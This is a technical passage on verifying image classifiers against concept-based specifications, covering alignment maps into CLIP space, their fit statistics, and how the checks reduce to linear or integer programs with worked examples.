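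When the concepts come first, the classifier is supposed to determine the class of x. A person can label each photograph in a test set, but B may contain infinitely many images. Taking the class from the classifier's answer makes the list depend on the answer under test. For example, if the classifier mislabels a stop sign as a speed limit, "octagon" is listed as irrelevant, since speed limit signs are round. "Octagon" may well score higher than "stop sign" for this image. The "if" part would then be false, and the specification would miss the mistake it was written to catch.

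The grammar can't state that a concept is irrelevant to x, so whoever writes the specification has to choose the list beforehand and keep it fixed for all of B. The list is part of the specification, and a proof involving hasCon means little to a reader who can't see it.

Canizales and colleagues count a concept as present if its mean-centered reading is positive, so they need no list of rivals, and extending the vocabulary doesn't change whether "stop sign" counts as present. Con_spec could express the same test, because rep may be any function. One adds a dummy concept, "zero", whose reading is always 0, and writes stop sign > zero. The result resembles the formula of Xie and colleagues, whose specification network outputs "yes" or "no" for whether there is a stop sign. The drawback of centering is that "present" then depends on the collection of pictures.

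### Two hard photographs

Even with a fixed list, some photographs are hard to judge. Suppose one shows a stop sign and a speed limit sign on the same post, and another shows a stop sign reflected in a shop window, with a real speed limit sign next to the window. The table also includes an ordinary stop sign in front of a shop for comparison. All the readings in it are invented.

| Photograph | Stop sign | Speed limit sign | Shop window |
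| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both signs on one post | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Reflected stop sign, real speed limit sign | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Real stop sign in front of a shop | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.26 |

In the photograph with both signs, "stop sign" has the highest reading, so the classifier must not answer "speed limit". If the reading for "speed limit sign" were 0.28, the "if" part would be false and the classifier would be allowed to answer "speed limit", even though the photograph still shows a stop sign. The English requirement forbids that answer for any picture of a stop sign, whichever sign stands out more.

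Restricting the list to irrelevant concepts doesn't help. Both signs are relevant, so neither counts as a rival, and hasCon is true for both. Suppose the specification also contains the reverse requirement, hasCon(x, speed limit sign) ⇒ ¬predict(x, stop). It now forbids both reasonable answers, and only a classifier that gives some third label passes. An expert who wants the stop sign to take priority can say so:

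stop sign > shop window ∧ speed limit sign > shop window ⇒ predict(x, stop)

This works for the post, but it tests for a sign by comparing against "shop window", and that comparison fails in front of a shop.

For a driver, the photograph with the reflected sign doesn't show a stop sign, and "speed limit" is the right answer. With only the two signs on the list, "stop sign" scores 0.25 and "speed limit" 0.24, so the right answer violates the requirement. Adding "shop window", which scores 0.27, fixes this. But it also makes hasCon false for the real stop sign in front of a shop, where the classifier may now answer "speed limit" without violating the requirement.

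No other formula over these three concepts can fix this, because both photographs rank "shop window" first, "stop sign" second and "speed limit sign" third. Con_spec uses only this order and the label, so any formula that allows the answer "speed limit" for the reflection also allows it for the real sign. Adding a concept such as "reflection" might separate the two, but a high reading for it wouldn't show that the stop sign is the reflected object.

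The examples also assume that "stop sign" scores high only when the image contains a sign or at least a picture of one. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) tested whether CLIP's scores reflect a concept's physical presence or are influenced by context. It reports failure rates of 40–50%, with CLIP often scoring images without a concept above images that contain it. These rates don't apply directly to hasCon, which compares several concepts within one image rather than one concept across images. Still, a street junction without a stop sign might score high for "stop sign" because of its surroundings, and the classifier's correct answer could then count as a violation.

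### Who supplies the concepts and comparisons

Mangal and colleagues expect domain experts to supply both the concepts and the strength predicates, just as experts supply the properties in other verification work. But their own 522 predicates come from the RIVAL10 annotations.

The work seems manageable. With ten classes and 18 concepts, an expert makes 180 yes-or-no judgments about which concepts are relevant to which class, and pairing relevant with irrelevant concepts then yields all 522 predicates. The expert could also remove pairs that make no sense, such as ears > tail for cats. For the 43 classes of German traffic signs, 18 concepts would take 774 judgments, but an expert on signs would want different concepts, and probably more of them to tell similar signs apart.

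Hu and colleagues also have the user mark the relevant concepts, and they list possible errors in these concepts among the threats to their study's validity. They plan to have vision-language models propose concepts automatically, which would save effort. But if CLIP, or a model with similar blind spots, both chose the concepts and supplied the readings, it might leave out rival concepts that it can't tell apart, such as "octagon" and "circle". A specification without them would be easier to check but would miss the confusions that matter for road signs.

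## Learned maps from a classifier's features into CLIP space

So far a concept reading has been the cosine between a concept direction and CLIP's embedding of the image. A proof that used this reading would have to reason about two networks, because in predict(x, truck) ⇒ wheels > ears the label comes from the classifier and the readings come from CLIP. The image encoder that Mangal and colleagues use, CLIP ViT-B/16, is a vision transformer with twelve layers, far deeper than the networks in the verification competition. Including it would make a proof infeasible even for a tiny classifier.

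The alignment map avoids this by estimating CLIP's embedding from the classifier's feature vector w:

r(w) = Mw + d,

where M is a matrix and d is an offset vector, and the concept reading becomes cos(r(w), c). The shortcut has uses outside proofs too. *CAFD* (2026), which describes a way of detecting faults in networks, cites an earlier technique that maps a network's features straight into CLIP space, which avoids running CLIP's image encoder on every image.

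### Fitting the map

M and d come from a least-squares problem over N training images x₁, …, x_N:

minimize (1/N) Σᵢ ‖M f(xᵢ) + d − v(xᵢ)‖².

Here f(xᵢ) is the classifier's feature vector for the i-th image and v(xᵢ) is CLIP's embedding of it. When both vectors have 512 entries, M has 262,144 entries and d has 512. The fit changes only M and d, leaving the classifier and both of CLIP's encoders fixed. The formula contains no class labels, captions or concept directions, so anyone can add a new concept later without refitting the map.

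The problem splits into 512 ordinary regressions, each predicting one entry of CLIP's embedding from the 512 features plus a constant. RIVAL10 has 21,000 training photographs, or about 41 per coefficient in each regression. Mangal and colleagues fit the regressions by gradient descent, with 50 passes over the photographs and a small penalty on large coefficients.

A more flexible function than an affine map would fit better but make the result harder to interpret. A large enough network placed between the two spaces could learn to detect wheels in a picture itself, so its success would show little about the classifier's features. An affine map can only take weighted sums of the existing features and add constants.

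### From stitched networks to CLIP

Learned maps between networks' features are older than CLIP. *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment* (Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to Lenc and Vedaldi, who in 2015 used a trained linear layer to join the lower layers of one network to the upper layers of another. They called the results "franken-CNNs". If the upper layers still work, the two networks must store similar information in a similar form. In 2021 other researchers used this "stitching" to judge the quality of a network's features and compared ways of training the joining layer, typically joining networks with the same architecture.

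Moayeri and colleagues used a much more varied set of 27 models, including convolutional networks and vision transformers, some trained with labels and some without, and eight versions of CLIP. All except the CLIP models were trained on ImageNet. The team fitted affine maps between pairs of these models on ImageNet's training photographs and tested the maps on its test photographs.

Their main measure is aligned accuracy. For a map from model A to model B, they pass test photographs through A's encoder, apply the map, and measure how often B's head chooses the right label. Aligned accuracy divided by B's normal accuracy is the retained accuracy. For example, if B's normal accuracy is 76% and its aligned accuracy is 70%, the retained accuracy is 92% (invented numbers). They also report R², the share of the variation in B's features that the map predicts. It is above 0.6 for many pairs, and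 higher when the two models have the same architecture or training.

Maps into CLIP space worked well. Maps from CLIP to other models did worse, which the paper attributes to the number of features. CLIP's embeddings are shorter than most of the other models' feature vectors, so they give the regression fewer predictors. Some small vision transformers have only 384 features, so an affine map from them can reach only a 384-dimensional slice of CLIP's 512-dimensional space and misses any information outside it.

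The maps turn ordinary classifiers into zero-shot classifiers, which compare the mapped features with caption embeddings. On a task with 17 broad categories, vision transformers trained without labels got 85% right. These models had about 25 million parameters, compared with CLIP's 80 million, and were trained on about 0.3% as many images. Most of them barely beat chance at recognizing digits, but they did far better than chance on textures, colors and shapes. Most also beat CLIP on colors, although the color test had only one plain patch for each of eleven colors.

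The shape test is relevant to the concern about stop signs and speed limit signs because its five shapes included circles and octagons. But the pictures were clean diagrams, and overall accuracy across five shapes doesn't show how often a model confuses circles with octagons.

### The map in the main case study

Mangal and colleagues map the features of a ResNet18, a fairly small convolutional network, into the space of CLIP ViT-B/16. The ResNet18 was trained on all of ImageNet, then only its head was retrained on RIVAL10's ten classes. On the test photographs, the map has an R² of 0.786, which the authors call high, and a mean squared error of 0.963, which they call low.

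They also repeat the test of the strength predicates with readings made through the map. The published grids for truck and car look much like those for CLIP's own readings, including the failures on "text". The authors take this and the two figures above as evidence that the spaces are well aligned.

The two figures are really one. Moayeri and colleagues rescale each model's features before fitting so that their entries have a variance of 4.5, and Mangal and colleagues follow their procedure. Dividing the error by this variance gives the R²:

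1 − 0.963 / 4.5 = 0.786.

So the low error gives no information beyond the high R². The formula is also a reason to doubt the R² itself, because the description of the rescaling suggests that 4.5 is the variance of all the entries pooled together. That variance would include the differences between the entries' average values, which the offset d can reproduce without any information about the image.

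When R² is computed with the variance pooled over all entries of the embeddings, a map that ignores the image can still score well. Suppose embeddings have two entries, where the first is 2 or 4 and the second is −2 or −4, each value half the time. The pooled average is 0 and the pooled variance is 10. A map that always answers (3, −3) has a mean squared error of 1, so it scores 1 − 1/10 = 0.9. CLIP's image embeddings lie in a narrow cone, so a constant answer would presumably score well above zero for them too. The paper doesn't report the score of a constant map, which would make the R² of 0.786 easier to interpret.

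### Faithful alignment

Mangal and colleagues call the two spaces faithfully aligned if some map r satisfies

r(f(x)) = v(x) for every image x.

With such a map, a reading computed from the classifier's features would always equal CLIP's own reading. The definition allows any function r, including non-linear ones, but even so it can be impossible to satisfy. Suppose two images have the same feature vector w, while CLIP gives them different embeddings u and v. The map has to send both to the same point p = r(w), which can't equal both u and v. The best compromise is the midpoint, since for every p

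‖p − u‖² + ‖p − v‖² ≥ ‖u − v‖² / 2.

A faithful map from the classifier's features to CLIP's embeddings exists only if CLIP gives the same embedding to every pair of images that share the same features. Such pairs are unavoidable because a color image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and no continuous function can turn them into 512 numbers without giving some different images the same result. There is no reason for CLIP to give the two images in each of these pairs the same embedding. A classifier trained to separate object classes can ignore what is painted on the side of a truck, while CLIP learned from texts that may mention it.

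Affine maps are also restricted because they preserve midpoints. If one photograph's features lie halfway between those of two others, its mapped embedding must lie halfway between theirs, regardless of the photograph's actual CLIP embedding.

Two photographs in the study show the mismatch, and Hu and colleagues add one where the map and CLIP agree. The last column gives the label obtained by comparing the mapped features with CLIP's captions for the ten classes.

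| Photograph | CLIP's label | Classifier's label | Label from the mapped features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A ship | ship | frog | frog |
| A plane | plane | ship | ship |
| Another ship | ship | dog | ship |

For the first ship, the mapped embedding is so far from CLIP's own embedding that it gets a different label. The classifier made the same mistake, so its feature vector probably resembles a frog's, and the map passed this on correctly. For the second ship, the features seem fine and the mistake arises in the head.

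Hu and colleagues found that ResNet18 mislabels 163 of the 5,000 test photographs and that CLIP labels 145 of those correctly. The mapped features led to CLIP's label for 84 of the 145 and to a different label for the other 61. The count covers only photographs that ResNet18 got wrong, so there may be more disagreements among the rest. Hu and colleagues attribute the 61 disagreements to the encoder, but a distorted map would produce the same result.

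Mangal and colleagues accept that the alignment isn't faithful. They argue that one has to check concept readings against photographs anyway, so one can check the readings made through the map, whether or not they match CLIP's. This is reasonable as long as the check can detect a bad reading. A proof that uses the map is therefore about readings of the classifier's feature vector, which may differ from CLIP's readings of the picture.

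### Maps since 2024

A vision transformer's final feature vector is essentially a sum of contributions from its parts, mainly the attention heads and the small networks between them. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024), in *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, give each part its own linear map and fit the maps jointly so that the mapped contributions add up to CLIP's embedding. They also push each map toward being orthogonal, meaning it rotates vectors without stretching them. A part that mostly responds to shape should then still do so after mapping.

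To test this, they described each part of a transformer by ten ImageNet classes, chosen once with the classifier's own head and once with CLIP's captions after mapping, and counted how many classes the two lists shared. They also measured one minus the average cosine similarity between the mapped embedding and CLIP's own.

| Method | Matching descriptions | Cosine distance from CLIP |
| --- | --- | --- |
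| One map for the whole vector | 8% | 0.23 |
| One map per part | 15.5% | 0.18 |
| One map per part, nearly orthogonal | 18.5% | 0.17 |

The single map is the type Mangal and colleagues use. A distance of 0.23 means an average cosine of 0.77, or an angle of about 40 degrees between the mapped embedding and the real one. That is large compared with the few degrees that separate a right caption from a wrong one, although an error changes a comparison only if it points along the difference between the two concept directions. Separate maps reduce the angle to about 34 degrees, but they would make a proof harder to compute, because the verifier would have to treat dozens of contribution vectors as unknowns instead of one feature vector.

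Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, keep the single affine map but change its input. They fit the map on 20% of ImageNet's training photographs. They argue that the features of a whole image describe what is visible, regardless of what the classifier based its label on. In their example, the usual method explains the label "cat" with "cushions". They instead find the six features that contribute most to the label, generate an artificial image that activates them, and map that image's features into CLIP space, which gives "whisker spots". Because the map was fitted only on photographs, it may be less accurate on artificial images.

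Non-linear maps have had less attention. Yamauchi and colleagues mention an earlier method that trains a small neural network in the opposite direction, from CLIP's text space to the weights of the classifier's head. Hu and colleagues note that more complex maps are possible, and Canizales and colleagues suggest that a small network might help with one of their classifiers, but both use affine maps. A non-linear map would make the verifier's problem harder, since the problem's constraints would no longer be linear.

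Canizales and colleagues need a map in both directions because they edit an embedding in CLIP space and then return it to the classifier. They prefer to fit the return map as a second least-squares problem with the roles of the two models swapped, which gave more stable results on edited embeddings than inverting M as well as possible.

To check the pair of maps, they train a linear model on labeled photographs to score a concept directly from the classifier's features, with 1 for present and 0 for absent. They then send the features to CLIP space and back, and score them again. These are the scores for one group of photographs, which evidently show horns and no wings:

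| Classifier | Horns, before | Horns, after | Wings, before | Wings, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP itself | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| ResNet18 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| VGG19 | 0.99 | 0.44 | 0.00 | 0.33 |

The authors consider the check passed for CLIP and ResNet18, but they set no limit in advance and accept relative changes of up to 65%. ResNet18 keeps the two concepts clearly apart, but for VGG19, an older and larger convolutional network, the mapping nearly erases the difference between them.

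They blame the step from VGG19's 4,096 features to CLIP's 512 dimensions. By the reasoning of Moayeri and colleagues, though, having more predictors should make the forward map easier to fit. The return map looks harder to fit, because an affine map from 512 dimensions can reach at most a 512-dimensional subspace of the 4,096-dimensional feature space. Comparing concept readings requires only the forward map, so the check may be too strict on VGG19 for that purpose. In the main experiments of Canizales and colleagues, VGG19 also seemed to rely on irrelevant concepts most often, and they suspect that the map, rather than the classifier, may be responsible.

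### Reading "wheels" off the class

The test of the strength predicates can't distinguish a reading for "wheels" from one that measures only how much a picture resembles a truck. This matters more once a map is involved. Even if the map picks up only the fact that the photograph shows a truck, it can still place the photograph where CLIP puts trucks, and there "wheels" reads higher than "ears". Proving that wheels > ears holds whenever the classifier answers "truck" would then be nearly circular, because the readings would reflect only that the photograph shows a truck.

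Such a map could even get higher satisfaction rates than CLIP itself. A least-squares map that receives only the class of each photograph would send every truck to the average CLIP embedding of all trucks, so each strength predicate would hold either for every truck or for none. If a predicate holds for 80% of trucks under CLIP's own readings, it would probably hold for that average embedding too, and its satisfaction rate would rise to 100%.

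This class-only map can also serve as a control. If it were fitted on the same photographs and its R² came close to 0.786, the feature vector would be adding little beyond the class. A stricter control would fit an affine map from the classifier's ten scores, which also reflect how strongly a photograph resembles each class. The head is linear, so the scores are Aw + b for some matrix A and vector b. Every affine map from the scores into CLIP space is therefore an alignment map whose matrix M has rank at most 10. The gap between the R² of the fitted score map and that of the full map would measure what the features contribute beyond the scores.

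Mangal and colleagues don't report either control, and neither do Hu and colleagues, who use the same map. The closest experiments are in the appendix of Moayeri and colleagues' paper.

In one experiment, the affine map was trained to classify ImageNet photographs by their captions rather than to reproduce CLIP's embeddings, which rewards it for keeping only class information. Averaged over four models, this map was about 5 points more accurate than the ordinary map on tasks related to ImageNet's classes, but about 11 points less accurate on unrelated tasks such as hair color, textures and shapes. So the ordinary map carries information that a class-trained one loses. In another experiment, a map fitted on photographs from a third of ImageNet's classes recovered nearly full accuracy on all the classes, although its target was another vision model, not CLIP.

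Both results count against the objection, but they come from maps fitted on hundreds of classes. The RIVAL10 map is fitted on only ten, so it has far less variety to learn from. However, the ResNet18 encoder learned to separate all of ImageNet's classes, so its features contain more information than the ten labels. It is unclear how much of that information the map uses.

The AUROC of 0.8 for mapped readings of RIVAL10's attributes doesn't show whether the readings detect the attributes themselves or only the classes that tend to have them, because it pools photographs from all classes. Suppose that 95% of the photographs in two classes show wheels, and 5% of those in the other eight. A score that is 1 for the two classes and 0 for the rest then has an AUROC of about 0.91 for "wheels", though it depends only on class. Moayeri and colleagues report that a linear classifier can name the class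 from the human attribute marks alone 94.5% of the time. A better test would measure whether, within the truck class, photographs with visible wheels read higher for "wheels" than those without.

### Reading a single late layer

Dankworth and colleagues object that the map uses the features of one late layer, which may no longer represent simple visual concepts. A classifier might detect red areas and straight edges in its early layers but represent only "stop sign" in the late one. A specification about redness would then fail even if the classifier had used redness to reach its answer.

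The evidence on color in the last layer is mixed. Moayeri and colleagues' tests with color patches suggest that most networks retain color information to the end, at least when the color fills the whole picture. On RIVAL10's photographs, however, color attributes were the least reliable and parts such as wheels the most.

Hu and colleagues also fitted a map from an earlier point in the same ResNet18, using the output of Residual Block 2 averaged over the positions in the image. This map has an R² of 0.749, against 0.786 for the late one, so the earlier features predict CLIP's embedding almost as well.

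The researchers wanted the second map to help locate faults. To test this, they randomized some weights in Residual Block 3, which lies between the early map's layer and the late map's. The late map should then disagree with CLIP more often than the early one, and it did: the late map disagreed on 1,183 photographs and the early one on 438. But the damaged classifier made 4,247 mistakes that they could analyze, so even the late map agreed with CLIP on most of them. The researchers call this surprising and leave finer localization to future work.

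The early map shows that the features don't have to come from the last layer. R² measures the fit to the whole embedding, not to individual attributes such as "red" or "octagonal", so it doesn't show that simple concepts are easier to read from earlier layers. Testing that would mean comparing the readings for each attribute from maps at several layers. A proof based on an earlier layer would also be harder, because the layers after it become part of the head, which is then no longer linear.

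## Reducing the check to a linear program

Both the label and the mapped concept readings depend on an image only through its feature vector. The proof therefore doesn't need to include the encoder, by far the largest part of the classifier, and only involves the vector's 512 numbers. For most of the formulas above, the check is a linear program, a standard optimization problem in which every condition is a linear inequality.

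### From images to feature vectors

Write enc for the encoder and h for the head, so that the classifier is f(x) = h(enc(x)). The reading of a concept with direction c is cos(r(enc(x)), c), where r is the alignment map. Deleting the encoder gives a reading rep′ that takes a feature vector w and returns cos(r(w), c). Let enc(B) be the set of feature vectors that the images in B produce. Theorem 1 of Mangal and colleagues then says that, for every formula e,

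(f, rep, B) ⊨ e if and only if (h, rep′, enc(B)) ⊨ e.

The classifier satisfies the formula on all images in B exactly when the head satisfies it on all their feature vectors.

To see why, take an image x with feature vector w. The strength predicate wheels > ears compares two numbers computed from r(w), so it is true of the image exactly when it is true of the vector. The same goes for predict(x, truck), which depends only on the scores h(w). Every other formula combines such statements with "not", "and" and "or", and the truth of a combination depends only on the truth of its parts. So each formula has the same truth value for x as for w. Checking a formula for every image in B is therefore equivalent to checking it for every vector in enc(B), because enc(B) contains exactly the feature vectors of the images in B.

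The theorem requires the feature vector to determine the readings. Readings computed with the alignment map meet this requirement by definition, so the theorem holds however badly the map fits. Mangal and colleagues also state the theorem for CLIP's own readings, but there the argument works only if the classifier is CLIP itself. With any other classifier, the feature vector doesn't determine CLIP's readings, because the alignment isn't faithful.

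Nobody has a formula for enc(B) when B is, say, all photographs of trucks, so the verifier searches a box that sets a lower and an upper limit for each of the 512 features. Mangal and colleagues take these limits from RIVAL10 photographs. If the head satisfies e on the whole box, the classifier satisfies e on every image whose feature vector lies in the box. If the head violates e somewhere in the box, the classifier may still satisfy e on all of those images, because the violating vector may be one that no image produces.

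### Why comparing two cosines is linear

A cosine involves dividing by the length of a vector, so a strength predicate doesn't look linear. But the length cancels. Let z = Mw + d be the mapped vector, and let p and q be two concept directions scaled to length 1. The first concept reads higher than the second if

(z·p) / ‖z‖ > (z·q) / ‖z‖.

Both sides have the same positive denominator, because both readings concern the same image. Multiplying by it leaves

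z·(p − q) > 0.

This describes a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. The boundary passes through the origin of CLIP's space and contains the vectors that make equal angles with p and q. The only exception is z = 0, where the cosine is undefined.

Substituting z = Mw + d turns the condition into one on the features:

n·w + t > 0, where n = Mᵀ(p − q) and t = d·(p − q).

Mᵀ is M with rows and columns swapped. The vector n has 512 weights, t is a single number, and both are the same for every image. The predicate wheels > ears therefore holds exactly when a weighted sum of the features exceeds a fixed value, so the features that satisfy it again form a half-space.

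The length ‖z‖ cancels because the formula compares two readings. Requiring the wheels reading to be above 0.25 would instead give z·p > 0.25‖z‖, which is not linear in z. Con_spec's formulas contain no numbers, which also keeps the proof linear. Requiring a mean-centered reading to be positive would be linear too, if one subtracts the average embedding from z before any rescaling.

The label gives linear conditions when the head is a single linear layer, as it is in the ResNet18. The score of class c is A_c·w + b_c, where A_c is the row of A that belongs to c. The classifier answers c if, for every other class k,

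(A_c − A_k)·w + (b_c − b_k) > 0.

With ten classes, this gives nine inequalities. When CLIP itself is the classifier, the scores are cosines between z and the embeddings of the class captions, so the length of z cancels from those comparisons too.

A counterexample to predict(x, truck) ⇒ wheels > ears is therefore a vector w that satisfies the 1,024 limits of the box, the nine inequalities for "truck", and n·w + t ≤ 0. Mangal and colleagues keep z as 512 extra unknowns and link it to w with 512 equations, which describes the same set of vectors w. Solving a linear program gives the largest value of a weighted sum under conditions like these, or shows that no vector satisfies them.

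Without the nine class inequalities, the check would not need a solver. Over a box, n·w + t is smallest when each feature with a positive weight is at its lower limit and each feature with a negative weight is at its upper limit. If this minimum is positive, the predicate holds in the whole box, whatever the label.

### How many programs a requirement takes

Ladner and colleagues explain that the question files in the verification competition define what a counterexample would be. A tool proves the property by showing that none exists.

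For the stop-sign requirement, hasCon(x, stop sign) ⇒ ¬predict(x, speed limit), a counterexample has to satisfy

hasCon(x, stop sign) ∧ predict(x, speed limit).

Suppose the list of concepts is "stop sign", "speed limit sign" and "tree", and the classifier has 43 labels. Then hasCon contributes two linear inequalities and the label contributes 42. The limits of the box are linear too. A counterexample must satisfy all these conditions at once, so a single linear program decides whether one exists. Each additional concept adds one inequality. Mangal and colleagues say that formulas with the prediction second, such as hasCon(ears) ⇒ ¬predict(truck), lead to integer linear programs, in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. With a linear head, this formula doesn't need that restriction.

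An "or" does cause trouble. If the rivals of "ears" are "beak" and "wings", a counterexample to a requirement with ¬hasCon(x, ears) in its "if" part may lie in either of two half-spaces, and one set of linear inequalities can't describe both at once. The simplest remedy is to solve one linear program for each rival. The requirement holds only if none of them finds a counterexample. The number of programs depends on the form of the requirement:

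| Requirement | Linear programs |
| --- | --- |
| predict(x, truck) ⇒ wheels > ears | 1 |
| hasCon(x, stop sign) ⇒ ¬predict(x, speed limit) | 1 |
| The same, with five separate speed limit labels | 5 |
| metallic > ears ∧ wheels > ears ⇒ predict(x, truck) ∨ predict(x, car), with five labels in all | 3 |
| ¬hasCon(x, ears) in the "if" part, with 17 rivals | 17 |
| Two such negated conditions in the "if" part | 289 |

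(The truck-or-car row ignores tied scores and has one program for each of the three wrong labels.)

Because the counts multiply, a solver with whole-number unknowns can be more convenient. Let gᵢ(w) be the lead of rival i over "ears", which is a linear function of w. Give each rival an unknown yᵢ that must be 0 or 1, choose a large number K, and require

gᵢ(w) ≥ −K(1 − yᵢ) for every rival i, and y₁ + y₂ + … ≥ 1.

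If yᵢ is 1, the reading for rival i must be at least as high as the reading for "ears". If yᵢ is 0, the inequality allows "ears" to lead by up to K, which excludes no point in the box when K is large enough. The last condition requires at least one yᵢ to be 1.

*When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) describes this technique, called big-M, as standard for logical conditions but potentially slow. Solvers usually begin by letting the yᵢ take fractional values. With K = 10 and both yᵢ at 0.5, "ears" may lead each rival by 5. The solver then has to rule out many cases that the original condition forbids, so the best K is the smallest valid one.

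### The violation margin

A bare "yes" or "no" doesn't show how badly a requirement fails. Mangal and colleagues therefore compute a violation margin. For the requirement predict(x, c) ⇒ p > q, the margin is

ε = the largest value of z·q − z·p

over all vectors in the box that the head labels c. A negative margin proves the requirement on the box. A positive margin comes with a counterexample, the vector w where the solver found the largest value. At exactly zero, the two readings are equal somewhere, and a tie also violates a strict comparison.

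The margin is not a difference between two cosines, because the derivation above multiplied by the length of z. At any given point,

z·q − z·p = ‖z‖ (cos(z, q) − cos(z, p)).

Doubling z doubles the margin but leaves both readings unchanged. In the runs on CLIP itself, some margins reach about 6, while two cosines can't differ by more than 2. Margins for different pairs of concepts aren't directly comparable either, since the readings of similar concepts can't differ as much.

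Dividing the margin by ‖z‖ gives the cosine difference at the solver's solution, but another point in the box may have a larger one, because the linear program favors long vectors. To find the largest cosine difference, one could pick a positive number δ and check whether any z in the box satisfies z·(q − p) ≥ δ‖z‖. This condition is not linear, but it is convex, so the check is still fairly easy to solve. Repeating it with different values of δ would narrow down the maximum.

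### An example with two features

The whole procedure fits on paper when the classifier has two features, w₁ and w₂, which both range from 0 to 1. Suppose the head answers "stop" if w₁ ≥ w₂ and "speed limit" otherwise. The alignment map is

z₁ = w₁, z₂ = 0.3w₁ + 0.8w₂,

and the concept directions are (1, 0) for "stop sign" and (0, 1) for "speed limit sign". "Stop sign" reads higher if z₁ > z₂, which simplifies to 0.7w₁ − 0.8w₂ > 0.

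Consider the requirement that the classifier must not answer "speed limit" when "stop sign" reads higher. A violation would need

0.7w₁ − 0.8w₂ > 0 and w₂ − w₁ > 0.

Multiplying the second inequality by 0.7 and adding it to the first gives −0.1w₂ > 0. But w₂ is never negative, so no violation exists, and the requirement holds on the whole square. A reader needs only the multipliers 1 and 0.7 to repeat the proof.

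The requirement in the other direction is that "stop sign" must read higher whenever the classifier answers "stop". Its violation margin is the largest value of

z₂ − z₁ = 0.8w₂ − 0.7w₁

under the condition w₁ ≥ w₂. For any w₁, the best choice of w₂ is w₂ = w₁, which gives 0.1w₁. The maximum is 0.1, at (1, 1), so the requirement fails. The failure doesn't depend on the tie between the two features there, since (1, 0.99) still gives 0.092.

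The head's label changes at w₂ = w₁, but the order of the concept readings changes at w₂ = 0.875w₁, because the map adds 0.3w₁ to the reading for "speed limit sign". Between these lines, the label is "stop" although the reading for "speed limit sign" is higher. This wedge covers a sixteenth of the square, or an eighth of the part labeled "stop".

A smaller box avoids the wedge. If w₁ lies between 0.8 and 1 and w₂ between 0 and 0.6, every point has the label "stop", and 0.8w₂ − 0.7w₁ is at most

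0.8 × 0.6 − 0.7 × 0.8 = −0.08.

The margin is negative, so the requirement holds on this box. These are the values at a few points:

| Features | Label | Mapped vector | z₂ − z₁ | Cosine difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 1) | stop | (1, 1.1) | 0.10 | 0.067 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | stop | (0.5, 0.55) | 0.05 | 0.067 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | stop | (0.8, 0.72) | −0.08 | −0.074 |
| (0.2, 0.9) | speed limit | (0.2, 0.78) | 0.58 | 0.720 |

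The points (1, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) violate the requirement by the same cosine difference, but the linear program returns (1, 1) because its mapped vector is twice as long. If the features ranged up to 2 instead of 1, the margin would be 0.2, but the cosine difference would still be 0.067.

### Heads with more than one layer

If the head is nonlinear, the strength predicates remain linear because they depend only on the alignment map, but the condition on the label does not. Many networks use ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero and leave other numbers unchanged, so each unit is either "on" or "off". Once the state of every unit is fixed, the head is linear and the method above applies, but k undecided units can require up to 2ᵏ linear programs.

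An alternative is to give the solver one whole-number unknown per unit. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) uses an exact encoding of this kind. If the input s of a unit lies between l and u, its output y = max(s, 0) is the solution of

y ≥ s, y ≥ 0, y ≤ s − l(1 − a), y ≤ u·a,

where a must be 0 or 1. With a = 1 the conditions force y = s, and with a = 0 they force y = 0. A unit whose input is never negative in the box, or never positive, needs no such unknown. So a smaller box helps twice, since it excludes some violations and also leaves fewer units undecided. For heads with several layers, Mangal and colleagues suggest an encoding of this sort or symbolic execution, which follows the possible paths through the head and collects the conditions for each.

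ReLU units make the problem much harder in the worst case. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) notes that without them the question is an ordinary linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time, meaning time that grows only moderately with the problem's size. With them it becomes NP-complete, so a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem in the large class NP. According to *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024), a single hidden layer and a single output are enough for this kind of hardness.

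Bollig explains the reason with a logic puzzle. The puzzle asks for true or false values that make a list of clauses true, such as "X₁ or X₂ or X₃". With 1 for true and 0 for false, the expression

1 − ReLU(1 − X₁ − X₂ − X₃)

is 1 if the clause is true and 0 if it is false. A small network can therefore count the true clauses. Further units can force each X to be 0 or 1, because ReLU(X − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − X) − 0.5 is zero only for those two values. Asking whether the count can reach the number of clauses then amounts to solving the puzzle.

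Real heads may be much easier than these constructed ones. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, relies mainly on bounds and case splits, and can switch to integer variables for small networks. Concept requirements could now also fit the competition's file format, VNN-LIB. Ladner and colleagues report that its first version couldn't express linear arithmetic constraints, which a condition like n·w + t ≤ 0 requires. Version 2.0 can, so a general verifier could take the head as its network and the strength predicate as a condition on the head's input.

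### Solver, run time and rounding

Mangal and colleagues used SCIP, a freely available optimization solver, and each specification took less than a few seconds on a 2.2 GHz server processor. SCIP is built for much harder problems, with whole-number unknowns and non-linear conditions, which it handles by solving a series of simpler problems, usually linear programs (Hojny, Besançon and colleagues, 2025, *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0*). The truck formula is already a linear program, so the check is quick even though the encoder has millions of parameters.

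Like nearly all solvers of its type, SCIP normally computes with rounded numbers and accepts small violations of the constraints. Its report that no counterexample exists is therefore very strong evidence but not quite a proof. Rounding matters most when the margin is close to zero. In the example with two features, the requirement that holds on the whole square has no slack near (0, 0). If a solver relaxes w₂ − w₁ ≥ 0 by 0.0001, it can return the point (0.0001, 0), where "stop sign" reads higher. This point is not a counterexample, because the head's answer there is "stop". A margin of −0.08 is much further from zero than such a tolerance.

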